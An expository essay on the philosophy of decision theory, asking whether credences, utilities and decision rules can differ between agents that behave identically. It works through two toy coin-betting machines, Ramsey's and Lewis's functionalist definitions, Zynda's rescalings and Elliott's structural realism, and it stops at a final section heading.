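# Do utilities, credences and decision algorithms differ only where behaviour differs?

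## Utility, credence and the functionalist way of defining them

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they are unsure what will happen. It describes an agent by its utilities, its credences and its decision rule. Utilities are numbers that represent how much the agent values each outcome. Credences are degrees of belief, usually numbers from 0 to 1. The decision rule determines a choice from the utilities and credences. The agent can be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program.

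Hardly anyone thinks that credences and utilities are numbers stored in people's heads, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns its readers against picturing credences that way. Something else must then make it true that an agent's credence in rain is 0.7 and not 0.6, and it becomes unclear whether two agents who would act alike in every situation could still differ in what they believe or value. One view, which builds on the work of the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician F. P. Ramsey (1903–1930) and the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001), is that they could not, because when we talk about beliefs and values we distinguish only between agents whose actual or possible behaviour differs. This view is a form of functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its functional role (the pattern of its causes and effects) and not by what it is made of.

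Whether the same behaviour can fit different sets of beliefs and values is a separate question from whether different mechanisms can implement the same set. Even a small machine that bets on coins raises both questions.

### The coin bettor

The machine observes a series of coin tosses. After h heads in n tosses, its credence that the next toss will land heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace. The rule gives 1/2 before any toss and 4/6, or about 0.667, after 3 heads in 4 tosses. Someone sometimes offers the machine a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads and nothing otherwise. The machine buys the ticket when its credence exceeds the price.

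An engineer could build this in more than one way. Machine A stores the two counts, h and n, and works out the fraction when an offer comes in. Machine B stores the number of tosses and 10 raised to the power of the credence, which is about 4.64 after 3 heads in 4 tosses. If someone then offers a ticket at 0.60, machine B computes 10 to the power of 0.60, which is about 3.98, and buys because 4.64 is larger. At 0.70 it gets about 5.01, so it declines. Machine A compares 0.667 with the price itself and makes the same decision in both cases.

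The machines also learn differently. Machine A adds one to a counter. If there were n tosses before the new one, machine B raises its stored number to the power n + 2, multiplies the result by 10 if the new toss landed heads, and then takes the (n + 3)th root. If the fifth toss lands heads, the stored number goes from about 4.64 to 5.18, which is 10 to the power of 5/7. Machine A gets the same fraction, 5/7, from 4 heads in 5 tosses.

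Since a larger exponent always gives a larger power of 10, the two machines agree at every price after every run of tosses, apart from rounding errors. But nothing in machine B's memory looks like a probability. If it also kept a number for tails, that number would be 2.15 after the first four tosses, and its numbers for heads and tails would multiply to 10, whereas the credences in heads and tails add up to 1. Machine B probably has the same credence as the other machine in a different notation, but that claim needs some account of what a credence is.

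### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists usually start with preference. An agent prefers one option to another if it ranks the first above the second, and it is indifferent if it ranks them equally. The standard theory then connects preference to belief and value by a formula. Suppose an option A leads to outcome O₁ if the world is in state S₁, to O₂ if it is in S₂, and so on, where exactly one of the states obtains. The expected utility of A is

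EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) · U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

where Cr is the agent's credence and U its utility. An agent that maximises expected utility picks an option for which this sum is highest. The coin bettor fits the formula if its utility is simply money gained or lost. With credence c in heads, a ticket at price p has expected utility c(1 − p) + (1 − c)(−p), which comes to c − p. Declining has expected utility 0. So the machine should buy whenever c exceeds p, as it does.

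At the beginning of the 20th century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numbers like these meant anything. If somebody chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we learn only the order of their preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that we could write this order as 3, 2, 1 or equally well as 100, 0, −8. Which numbers we use can change which option has the highest expected utility, so if only the order is real, we can't use the expected utility formula to work out which option is best.

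The answer that became standard, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in their 1944 book on game theory, uses choices that involve chance. If an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, we can set the utility of milk at 0 and of tea at 1. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 we assign to the freezing and boiling points of water. The utility of coffee is then the probability of tea in a lottery between tea and milk that the agent likes exactly as much as coffee for certain. If that lottery gives an even chance of each, coffee has utility 1/2. If it gives only a one-in-five chance of tea, coffee has utility 1/5. The agent ranks the three drinks in the same order in both cases, but the utilities differ because the preferences about lotteries differ.

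This works only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. For instance, the agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not run in a circle. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if preferences meet a short list of such conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does, and any two such functions differ at most in their zero and their unit. This is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility.

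Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method uses lotteries with known odds, so the agent's credences are fixed in advance. In most choices, the odds aren't known. Ramsey had dealt with this harder problem eighteen years earlier by deriving both utilities and credences from the same set of preferences.

### Ramsey's "Truth and Probability"

In his 1926 essay, Ramsey argued that the degree of a belief, or how strongly we hold it, depends on what the belief causes, and roughly on how willing it makes us to act. He rejected the idea that a strong belief is an intense feeling, because the things we take most for granted come with almost no feeling.

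An action depends on both desires and beliefs, so a choice by itself does not reveal either. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs how Ramsey separated them. Ramsey starts with a proposition N whose truth the agent does not care about, for example that the number of stars is even. Suppose the agent prefers sun to snow and is offered two gambles. The first gives sun if N and snow otherwise, and the second gives snow if N and sun otherwise. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles, its credence in N must be 1/2, because any other credence would make one of them the better bet.

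With N in hand one can build a scale for utility. Set snow at 0 and sun at 1. If the agent is indifferent between a cloudy day and the gamble on N between sun and snow, the cloudy day has utility 1/2. If a drizzly day is worth the same as a gamble on N between cloud and snow, it has utility 1/4. Repeating the step gives as fine a ruler as one likes. The last step measures credences in everything else. Take some proposition X, and find outcomes a, b and c such that the agent is indifferent between a for certain and the gamble that yields b if X is true and c if it is false. Then

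Cr(X) = (U(a) − U(c)) / (U(b) − U(c)).

If the agent is indifferent between drizzle and a gamble that brings sun if Labour wins the next election and snow otherwise, its credence in a Labour win is (1/4 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 1/4.

The last formula, Ramsey's, also applies to the coin bettor if we assume that it values money at face value. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, both machines buy at any price below 2/3 and at no price above it. A ticket bought at 2/3 yields 1/3 on heads and −2/3 on tails, and at that price each machine is on the border between buying and not buying, which yields 0. The formula therefore gives (0 + 2/3)/(1/3 + 2/3) = 2/3 for both machines, and the 4.64 does not enter the calculation.

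Bradley argues that Ramsey was neither a behaviourist, who holds that statements about the mind are really statements about behaviour, nor an operationalist, who holds that a quantity is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. Ramsey assumed from the start a psychological theory that people act in the way they think most likely to bring about what they desire. He regarded this theory as only a useful approximation. He showed how to measure belief given the theory, without trying to justify the theory itself.

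*The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott 2024) makes a related point about representation theorems in general. Elliott agrees with critics that such a theorem shows only that an agent behaves as if it had certain credences and utilities, but thinks this is harmless. One could also prove a theorem about how mass and velocity combine to give momentum, and nobody would expect it to establish that mass exists or conclude from it that mass is nothing over and above momentum. Such theorems explain why the numbers make sense, once we accept that there is something for them to measure.

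In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), a short postscript to his 1926 essay, Ramsey replaced the psychological interpretation of subjective probability with one on which it is a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. So the functionalist view has roots in Ramsey's work, but we should not attribute all of it to him.

An agent's preferences can also differ from what it would choose. Richard Jeffrey, another pioneer of decision theory, objected that you can't offer somebody sun if Labour wins and snow if it loses without first persuading them that you can control the weather, which changes the beliefs you meant to measure. Bradley suggests asking people which gamble they would prefer if both were reliable. This brings back some introspection, but only about preferences, not degrees of belief. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that there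 are at least two notions of preference, the agent's present ranking of the options and its disposition to choose if it faced them, and that Ramsey's theorem derives credences and utilities only from the ranking.

The coin bettor avoids this problem because only tosses, not offers, change its credence. In people the two notions can differ, which matters for any argument that begins from behaviour, because behaviour consists of what an agent would do. The relevant notion of behaviour here is the input-output function, which maps every sequence of inputs a system could receive, including those it never receives, to what it would then do. A machine that copies machine A for a thousand tosses and then never buys again has a different input-output function from A, even if someone destroys it after five hundred tosses.

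### Turning a theory into a definition

Ramsey also supplied the tool for the next step, in "Theories", an essay about science in general that he wrote in 1929 and that was published in 1931, after his death. A scientific theory introduces new terms, such as "electron", for things nobody has seen. Ramsey replaced each new term with a variable and added "there are some things such that" at the front of the theory. The result, now called the theory's Ramsey sentence, contains none of the new terms but has the same consequences as the original theory for everything we could already talk about.

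Lewis turned the device into a method of definition. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he divided the vocabulary of a newly proposed theory into T-terms, which the theory introduces, and O-terms, which are all the others. If exactly one set of things fits the Ramsey sentence, we can define each T-term as the name of the thing that plays the corresponding role in the theory. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis applied the method to the mind. He proposed that common-sense psychology is also a theory, "folk science rather than professional science", and that words like "belief" and "pain" are its theoretical terms.

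A toy theory shows how this goes. It has three lines:

1. Seeing mostly heads causes a system to believe that heads is likely.
2. Switching a system on causes it to want money.
3. Believing that heads is likely and wanting money together cause a system to buy a cheap ticket on heads when someone offers one.

The T-terms are "believe that heads is likely" and "want money". We understand the rest already. To ramsify the theory, join the three lines into one long sentence, and rewrite it so that the mental terms are names of states: seeing mostly heads causes a system to be in the state of believing that heads is likely, and so on. Then put x for the state of believing and y for the state of wanting, wherever they occur, and add the opening words:

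There are states x and y such that seeing mostly heads puts a system in x, switching the system on puts it in y, and being in both causes it to buy a cheap ticket on heads when someone offers one.

This is the Ramsey sentence of the toy theory, and it no longer contains any mental words. To believe that heads is likely is to be in the state that plays the role of x, and to want money is to be in the state that plays the role of y. We cannot define either state without mentioning the other, but the definitions are not circular, because the Ramsey sentence defines both at once.

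Both betting machines fit. In machine A, x is the count of heads being high relative to the count of tosses. In machine B, x is the stored number being high, say above 3.16 (10 to the power of 1/2). In both, y is the running of the routine that compares and buys. These are the realisers, the physical or computational states that fill the roles. According to *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms*, Lewis holds that a theoretical term picks out, for each way the world could be, whatever realises the theory there.

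Three lines are too few for a serious definition. If machine A first computes its fraction and copies it into a separate register, the counts and the register are both candidates for x, and nothing in the sentence determines which one it is. Lewis relied on common-sense psychology having far more connections between its terms, enough to leave a single best candidate. Elliott notes that the role of belief can include sensitivity to evidence as well as links to preference. The coin bettor's tosses belong in the definition of its credence along with its purchases, so an input-output function is a better basis than a list of choices at one moment.

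### The argument and its two weak points

With these pieces in place we can write out the argument for the view that beliefs and values are no finer than behaviour.

1. The terms "credence" and "utility" get their whole meaning from the theory they occur in. A system has certain credences and utilities just in case it has states that stand in the relations the theory lays down for them.
2. Apart from those terms, the theory's vocabulary covers only what goes into a system and what comes out of it.
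3. Two systems with the same input-output function do not differ in anything that this remaining vocabulary can describe.
4. So any credences and utilities that we may correctly attribute to one of them, we may correctly attribute to the other.

A defender can extend the argument to decision rules and decision algorithms (the step-by-step procedures by which systems choose) by adding them to the terms that the theory defines. The conclusion seems right for machines A and B, but the argument has two weak points as a general proof.

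A Ramsey sentence is true only if some inner states exist and stand in the right causal relations, and a system's input-output function alone does not guarantee that they do. A device that looked up every response in one enormous table could respond to every ticket as machine A does, yet it might contain no states corresponding to x and y. If so, it would have no credence, even though it would behave exactly like an agent with credence 2/3.

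A natural reply is that every system with machine A's input-output function has a state that could be x. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, any such system is disposed to buy a ticket on heads at any price below 2/3, however it works inside, and x could be that disposition. One objection is that the disposition hardly seems to cause the buying in the way a counter does. Another is that if we may define states as we please, the requirement that they exist becomes empty. Elliott raises a parallel worry about measurement. The relations that our numbers represent must be natural ones, because someone free to invent relations can find a match for almost any assignment of numbers.

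So whether the argument succeeds depends largely on what counts as a state. If any disposition counts, the argument succeeds, and the Ramsey sentence adds almost nothing to a description of behaviour. That will suit constructivists, who take credences and utilities to be only summaries of a pattern of preferences. If x and y have to be distinct states with causal roles, as realists about credences would insist, then step 4 does not follow. It may still hold for many pairs of systems, and it does hold for machines A and B, because each has something inside that the tosses change and that causes the purchases.

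The other weak point is premise 2, because somebody has to decide what counts as an input and what counts as an output. Taking roots and powers requires more computation than adding one to a counter, so machine B will probably use more electricity than machine A and take longer over each toss. If electricity use counts as an output, the machines have different input-output functions and the argument does not apply to them. Most people would exclude electricity use because it has nothing to do with coins and bets. It is less obvious what to exclude for a human being. A hesitation before answering might be part of what the person does or a by-product of how the brain does it.

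Descriptions of inputs can also contain hidden assumptions about what a person believes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that if someone is offered an apple or a banana and thinks the banana is wax, their choosing the apple is not evidence of how they rank apples and real bananas. Describing the input as "a choice between an apple and a banana" therefore already assumes something about their beliefs. Describing it as a pattern of light on the retina avoids this, but then the laws of common-sense psychology no longer apply in any simple way.

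Lewis's method does not support premise 2. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, O-terms are all the scientific vocabulary that the new theory did not introduce, so they need not be limited to observations or to inputs and outputs. His method would apply equally well to a theory of belief that included terms for memory or regions of the brain, and the resulting definitions could distinguish systems that behave alike. Any support for the premise must therefore come from decision theory. Decision theory does provide some, because the expected utility formula contains states of the world, outcomes and options, but nothing about storage or computation. But this support depends on our choice of decision theory to define the terms, and someone who thinks that beliefs have an essential inner structure will say that we chose a theory that leaves too much out.

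### What it means for a question to have no answer

Functionalists often say that certain questions about an agent have no answer. This can mean at least three largely unrelated things.

Sometimes the difference is only one of notation. It makes no sense to ask whether the length of a pencil is a whole number, because 19 centimetres and 7.48 inches are the same length. Elliott gives the example of a made-up unit, the schmetre. An object's length in schmetres is 2 to the power of its length in metres, so 1 metre is 2 schmetres, 2 metres are 4 and 4 metres are 16. To find the combined length of two rods laid end to end, we multiply their lengths in schmetres, whereas we would add their lengths in metres. This scale is inconvenient but not wrong. Machine B's number works in the same way, with 10 in place of 2. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the credence is "really" 0.667 or 4.64,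 provided that we also convert the price, as machine B does.

Other rival descriptions are not translations of each other, and the facts do not determine which is correct. Suppose somebody claims that the coin bettor minds losing money twice as much as it likes gaining it, and that its credence in heads after 3 heads in 4 tosses is 0.8. A ticket at price p then has expected utility 0.8(1 − p) − 2(0.2)p, which is positive exactly when p is below 2/3. This claim fits every purchase after those tosses, and it fits purchases after any other run if we replace each credence c in the original description with 2c/(1 + c). Credences of 0.8 and 0.667 on the same scale are different, but the machine's behaviour does not favour either.

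Tickets on tails would distinguish these two descriptions. An agent with credence 1/3 in tails who weighs gains and losses equally would pay up to 1/3 for one, whereas an agent with credence 0.2 who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would pay only up to 1/9. But the machine takes no such tickets, and if its beliefs and values are no more fine-grained than its input-output function, there is no further fact to discover about which description is right, unless some standard of reasonable belief and desire breaks the tie, as Lewis hoped in his work on interpreting other minds.

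Finally, a question may have an answer that concerns the realiser and not the agent's beliefs or values. For example, we could open the machine's case to see whether it keeps counts or a power of ten. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats motivation similarly. If psychologists found that 23 separate factors drive a person's choices through a complex network of inhibition and reinforcement, the theory would represent the whole network by one utility function, without specifying how it works. The factors would be real, but an agent-level description, which covers the beliefs, values and choices of the whole system, would leave them out.

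According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *David Lewis*, Lewis brought together the motives for functionalism and for the identity theory, on which mental states are physical states. If a belief is whatever state fills the role, then the belief in machine A is a state of two counters and the belief in machine B is a state of something else. Both machines still believe to the same degree that heads is likely, since having the belief means having some state that fills the role.

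The line between agent and realiser again depends on the defining theory. Suppose we added to the toy theory the claim that a system with a firm belief answers faster than one with a weak belief. The time that machine B spends on its roots and powers would then be evidence of how firmly it believes, and no longer a detail of its engineering.

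## The same preferences written with different numbers

Machine B stores a different number from machine A but buys the same tickets, because it also converts the price. This kind of rewriting raises a problem for representation theorems. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) pointed out that preferences that maximise expected utility with credences that obey the laws of probability also maximise a different quantity with credences that break those laws. He concluded that someone who can be represented as having probabilities for credences does not necessarily have them.

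Under the laws of probability, a certain event gets 1, no event gets less than 0, and if two events exclude each other, the credence that one or the other happens is the sum of the credences in each. Zynda replaced each probability p with 9p + 1. This gives 10 to a certain event and 1 to an impossible one, and its values do not follow the sum rule.

### Five descriptions of one choice

Suppose somebody offers an agent a choice between two tickets on tomorrow's weather. Ticket D pays 10 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains. Ticket R pays 6 if the day is dry and 8 if it rains. The agent values money at face value, and its credence is 0.7 in a dry day and 0.3 in rain. The expected utility of ticket D is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and that of ticket R is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6, so the agent prefers D. Here are this description and four rewritings of it:

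| Credences | Dry | Rain | Value of ticket D | Value of ticket R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 6.6 |
| 10p | 7 | 3 | 70 | 66 |
| 9p + 1 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 63 | 59.4 |
| 10 to the power p | 5.01 | 2.00 | 10,000,000 | about 3,980,000 |
| square root of p, with a risk function | 0.837 | 0.548 | 7 | 6.6 |

Elliott's draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proves that rewritings of these four kinds rank all acts, not just a pair of tickets, as expected utility does. The simplest rewriting, 10p, multiplies every credence by 10. This multiplies every expected utility by 10 and so leaves the ranking unchanged. People do much the same when they give credences as percentages.

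With Zynda's numbers, the ordinary formula ranks the tickets wrongly. Credences of 7.3 and 3.7 would give ticket D 7.3 × 10 + 3.7 × 0 = 73 and ticket R 7.3 × 6 + 3.7 × 8 = 73.4, putting R above D. The new rule multiplies each credence by the corresponding utility, subtracts that utility once, and adds the results. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, the total is always 9 times the expected utility. Ticket D gets (73 − 10) + (0 − 0) = 63, and ticket R gets (43.8 − 6) + (29.6 − 8) = 59.4.

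The credences also combine differently. If the 0.7 for a dry day is made up of 0.4 for sunshine and 0.3 for cloud without rain, Zynda's numbers for these are 4.6 and 3.7. We add them and subtract 1 to get the 7.3 for a dry day.

Both 10p and 9p + 1 are linear in p, but a rewriting does not have to be linear. We can also replace each credence p with 10^p. The rule is then to raise each rewritten credence to the power of the corresponding utility u and multiply the results. Since (10^p)^u = 10^(pu), and multiplying powers of 10 adds their exponents, the product is 10 to the power of the expected utility, which is 10^7 for ticket D and 10^6.6 for ticket R. A larger exponent gives a larger power of 10, so the ranking stays the same.

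The last rewriting also involves a risk function. In rank-dependent utility theories, which allow for people's attitudes to risk, an agent values a ticket by starting from the worst payment it can bring and adding each possible improvement, weighted by r(c). Here c is the agent's credence that it will do at least that well, and r is its risk function. If r(x) = x², the agent is cautious, because an improvement in which it has credence 1/2 gets a weight of only 1/4.

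If we replace each probability with its square root, the agent's credence in a dry day becomes 0.837, which it squares to get a weight of 0.7, apart from rounding. Ticket D guarantees nothing and pays 10 more if the day is dry, so its value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Ticket R guarantees 6 and pays 2 more if it rains, so its value is 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.6. The agent in this description is more confident of each outcome than the original agent, but its caution exactly cancels the extra confidence. Elliott's draft shows that we can do this with any distortion that preserves the order of the credences and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

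Requiring credences to add up to 1 does not always rule out the trick. If dry and rain are the only two states, credences of 0.8 and 0.2 add up to 1, and a risk function that turns 0.8 into 0.7 and 0.2 into 0.3 gives the tickets the same values, 7 and 6.6.

### How many agents do the five descriptions describe?

Constructivists answer that the five descriptions are equivalent. Patrick Maher, a philosopher of science, held that attributions of probability and utility are "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". If that is right, each description is true exactly when the agent has the preferences that all five represent. The view also makes credences as respectable as preferences, which seem easier to observe. But it weakens ordinary explanations. We say that somebody bought ticket D because they were confident of a dry day. If their confidence only summarises a pattern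 that includes the purchase, it is not clear how it could have caused the purchase.

Numerical realism, at the other extreme, is the view that at most one assignment of numbers to an agent's credences is correct. This view is natural if you imagine the agent doing arithmetic, because an agent who writes 0.7 in a notebook and multiplies it by 10 seems to have a credence of 0.7, not 7.3.

In a draft, Elliott reads a 2008 paper by the philosopher Alan Hájek as assuming numerical realism, at least tacitly. Hájek asked why we should privilege the probabilistic description over Zynda's. He considered the reply that the two have the same structure, so choosing between them is a matter of convention. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences obey the laws of probability. Hájek answered, in what he called a perhaps flat-footed way, that the thesis refers to the laws as mathematicians state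 them, and Zynda's numbers break those laws. He added that anyone who wants a broader thesis should state it in broader terms.

Elliott objects that Hájek's answer follows only if just one description can be correct. Functions that assign numbers to events obey or break the laws of probability. A credence is a state of the agent, probably a pattern of connections between neurons, rather than a function, and one state can have both a probabilistic and a non-probabilistic description. In his book on measurement, Elliott quotes David Builes and colleagues as saying that there is nothing "0.69-ish" about a degree of confidence. This holds even if the agent writes the numbers in a notebook. An agent who writes 70 and divides by 100 at the end has the same opinion about the weather as one who writes 0.7.

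Scalar realists accept that much and argue from a parallel with utilities. Most decision theorists regard the zero and the unit of utility as arbitrary because we can change both without changing the preferences, even if we keep the same credences and formula. If we instead keep the same utilities and formula, we can multiply all the credences by a positive constant without changing the preferences, but in general no other change to the credences preserves them. So a scalar realist treats 0.7 and 7 as the same credence on two scales, and treats the other three rewritings as descriptions of different agents.

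Elliott agrees about 0.7 and 7, but thinks that scalar realists go wrong when they hold everything else fixed. The same test would rule out good scales of length, such as the schmetre, which is 2 to the power of the length in metres. According to Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is its stiffness times the distance stretched, so stretching a spring with a stiffness of 3 newtons per metre by 2 metres takes 6 newtons. Two metres are 4 schmetres, and if we put 4 into the law we get 12 newtons. A stretch of 0 metres is 1 schmetre, so we would even get a force of 3 newtons for an unstretched spring.

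We can repair the law by rewriting the force in the same way, as 2 to the power of the force in newtons. The law then becomes "force equals stretch to the power of stiffness". For our spring this gives 4³ = 64, which is correct because the force is 6 newtons and 2⁶ = 64. We can also rescale lengths as Zynda does, writing m metres as 9m + 1. Rods of 2 and 3 metres then measure 19 and 28, and end to end they measure 46, which is 19 + 28 − 1. All these scales describe the same rods and springs.

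### Elliott's test

Elliott calls his own position structural realism. He holds that credences are real psychological quantities that exist independently of preferences and help cause them. We can write credences in any format as long as we also rewrite the rule that connects them to preferences.

This permission needs a limit. If it were enough to find some rule that gives the right preferences, every rewriting would pass and structural realism would collapse into constructivism. Elliott's solution is to compare whole theories instead of single agents. A decision theory, as he uses the term, has a formula that assigns values to acts, a rule that preferences follow those values, and restrictions on what may go into the formula. In the simple case, two theories have the same ingredients, such as one credence function and one utility function each. They have the same structure if we can translate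 each ingredient separately, so that two conditions hold:

1. The translation works point by point. A single one-to-one function turns each old number into a new one, regardless of which event or outcome the number belongs to.
2. The translation preserves the way preferences depend on the ingredients. Whatever credences and utilities we start with, a set of preferences fits them in the old theory exactly when it fits their translations in the new one.

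The word "separately" matters because expected utility theory treats belief and value as independent, so any credences it allows can go with any utilities it allows. If we translate a credence of 0.7 as 5.01 for an agent who wants money, we must also translate it as 5.01 for an agent who wants to get rid of money.

The rewritings 10p, 9p + 1 and 10 to the power p all pass. Each uses one function to translate every credence and leaves the utilities unchanged, and the derivations above work for any credences and utilities. Any other one-to-one function also passes, because the new formula can include its inverse, applied before multiplying by the utility.

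The risk-function version is harder to judge because it has three ingredients and expected utility theory has only two. On the standard interpretation, expected utility theory is the special case where the risk function makes no difference (r(x) = x), so the original agent corresponds to one with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 and no special attitude to risk. The agent with credences of 0.837 and 0.548 and a cautious risk function has a different psychology, even though it prefers the same tickets.

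Alternatively, we could treat the credence of expected utility theory as a coarse description of two things working together. A credence of 0.7 could then be realised by 0.837 with the squaring function, or by 0.7 with the neutral function. The coarse and detailed descriptions would be compatible but would still differ in meaning, because 0.837 describes only part of what expected utility theory's 0.7 describes. Letting utilities vary with the state of the world also reproduces the same preferences from different credences, and Elliott argues that this version fails the test too.

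This raises a difficulty, which Elliott notes in part. The square root is a one-to-one function, so there is also a theory in which 0.837 is merely another way to write 0.7. Its formula squares each credence before multiplying by the utility. An agent described by this theory and a cautious agent with a credence of 0.837 would both square 0.837. They differ because the second agent's caution is separate from its credence, and could have been different while the credence stayed the same.

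A functionalist can accept this distinction if some possible input would lead to a difference in behaviour. Suppose a heavy loss would make the agent more cautious without changing its opinion about the weather. The loss is an input, and the agent's later choices are part of its input-output function. An agent whose squaring is only notation would choose differently after the same loss. If no possible input would separate caution from confidence, the functionalist will doubt that the agent has two attitudes instead of one. A structural realist can still hold that it has two if two separate internal states combine to cause its preferences.

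### Is only the order real?

Zynda drew a different lesson from his example. He thought representation theorems can support probabilism only if we treat degrees of belief as something less than real numerical quantities, or if we add other considerations, such as simplicity, that single out the probabilistic description as the true one. Philosophers now associate him with weak realism, the view that only the features shared by all the rival descriptions are real. All of them rank a dry day above rain, so on this view the ranking is real, but the size of the gap is not, because it is 0.4 in the probabilistic description and 3.6 in Zynda's.

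Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that a ranking alone leaves out too much. If only the ranking is real, an agent can think one thing more likely than another but cannot think it much more likely, and no agent can be more confident of something than another agent is. In their example, the size of the gap seems to matter. Almost nobody has to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney as the alien might take a moment.

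The weather tickets raise the same problem for a bare ranking of likelihoods. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in a dry day and 0.4 in rain also thinks a dry day is more likely. But ticket D is worth 6 to this agent and ticket R is worth 6.8, so it prefers R if it values money in the same way.

Meacham and Weisberg think that anyone who dismisses all such rewritings as notation must accept this consequence. Their own example is 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.7 into 1.33 and 0.3 into −0.57. Elliott's comparison with length is a good reply. Metres and schmetres have no addition in common, but both scales record how the length of a joined rod depends on the lengths of its parts. In the same way, every format preserves the difference between a credence of 0.7 and one of 0.6, which becomes the difference between 7.3 and 6.4 in Zynda's numbers and between 5.01 and 3.98 in powers of 10. Zynda called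 the resulting notion "purely ordinal", but Elliott adds that Zynda may have meant only that it is not numerical, in which case their views are closer than they seem.

A ranking can also contain more information than a single comparison. Neth (2025), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, proposes that comparative judgements are psychologically real, while the numbers are only devices for talking about them. Suppose an agent thinks that rain is exactly as likely as drawing one of the first 30 balls from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and that each ball is as likely to be drawn as any other. These comparisons amount to a credence of 0.3 in rain. Neth proves that if an agent makes enough comparisons and they meet certain conditions, exactly one probability function represents them. This gives meaning to "much more likely" for agents that have compared many possibilities, but not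 for an agent that has considered only two kinds of weather.

### Objections to defining credence by preference

Many philosophers deny that preferences could define credences. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagine a Zen monk who looks across a valley and believes there is a mountain on the other side, but is indifferent between all things, so he prefers no bet to any other. If credences are patterns in preferences, he has no credences, which seems wrong. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should take degree of belief as a primitive concept.

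A functionalist can reply that the monk's input-output function covers more than bets. He might name the mountain if someone asked, and he would walk home by the right path if a noise startled him out of his indifference. But suppose he is so indifferent that nothing would ever make him do either. Elliott identifies credences by their normal role in relation to evidence and behaviour, which suggests that the monk could still have a belief because states like his guide action in most people. This lets the monk have a belief, but it gives up the claim that beliefs differ only where behaviour differs. Two monks could behave identically whatever happened to them and still have different beliefs about the mountain. Anyone who wants to keep the claim must say there is no fact about which mountain such a monk believes in, and I doubt many people would find that obvious.

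Meacham and Weisberg describe a related case in which Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that a certain plan will endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe and acts on it. A representation theorem will still assign him his old credences and utilities, because it depends only on his preferences. Meacham and Weisberg compare this with a cash machine, which we can represent as a tireless bank teller although it isn't one.

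The cash machine is the weaker example, since it matches a teller only over a narrow range of inputs and couldn't answer a request for directions, for instance. A functionalist will ask what makes Holmes's new credences Moriarty's. If they affect what Holmes would say or notice, his input-output function has changed, and there is no puzzle. If they affect nothing, the functionalist will deny that he has them. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this denial and answer that it relies on an extra assumption tying credences to preferences, which is the assumption they want defended.

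They then argue that no version of the assumption is satisfactory. If it is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. Neth describes the best-known case, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Some people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If nothing has a utility of 0 and one million has a utility of 1, the first preference fits expected utility only if five million has a utility below 1.1, and the second fits only if it has a utility above 1.1.

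If the assumption is instead a stipulation about what "credence" and "utility" mean, decision theory gives no useful advice, because every agent with credences and utilities in that sense maximises expected utility by definition. People with Allais's preferences have no credences in this sense.

The functionalist's best reply to the evidence is to define credences with a theory other than expected utility theory, which Lewis's method allows. A rank-dependent theory with the cautious risk function r(x) = x², for example, fits both of Allais's preferences if one million has a utility of 1 and five million a utility of 2. The certain million is then worth more than the lottery (1 against about 0.99), and the 10% chance of five million is worth more than the 11% chance of one million (0.02 against about 0.012). Meacham and Weisberg themselves say that rank-dependent theories describe people better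 than expected utility theory does. But this reply makes risk functions part of the theory that defines credences, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to treat them as a mathematical trick.

Neth's approach also answers, at least partly, the objection that the advice to maximise expected utility is empty. It derives an agent's comparisons of likelihood from a small class of choices, between receiving a prize if X happens and receiving the same prize if Y happens. An agent that prefers the prize to depend on X thinks X more likely. Its other choices can violate expected utility theory, so the advice can still correct them.

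However, even simple bets can mislead us about an agent's credences. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* argues that an agent's credence in a proposition can differ from its credence that the proposition would be true if the agent bet on it. Someone may be almost certain that they will make no bets today, yet refuse to bet on it at any price, because the bet would make it false. Meacham and Weisberg add that beliefs are connected with fear, perception and memory as well as with preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. These points count against defining credence by betting or by preference alone, but much less against a functionalist definition that includes everything the agent would do in response to everything it could encounter.

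### What machine B stores

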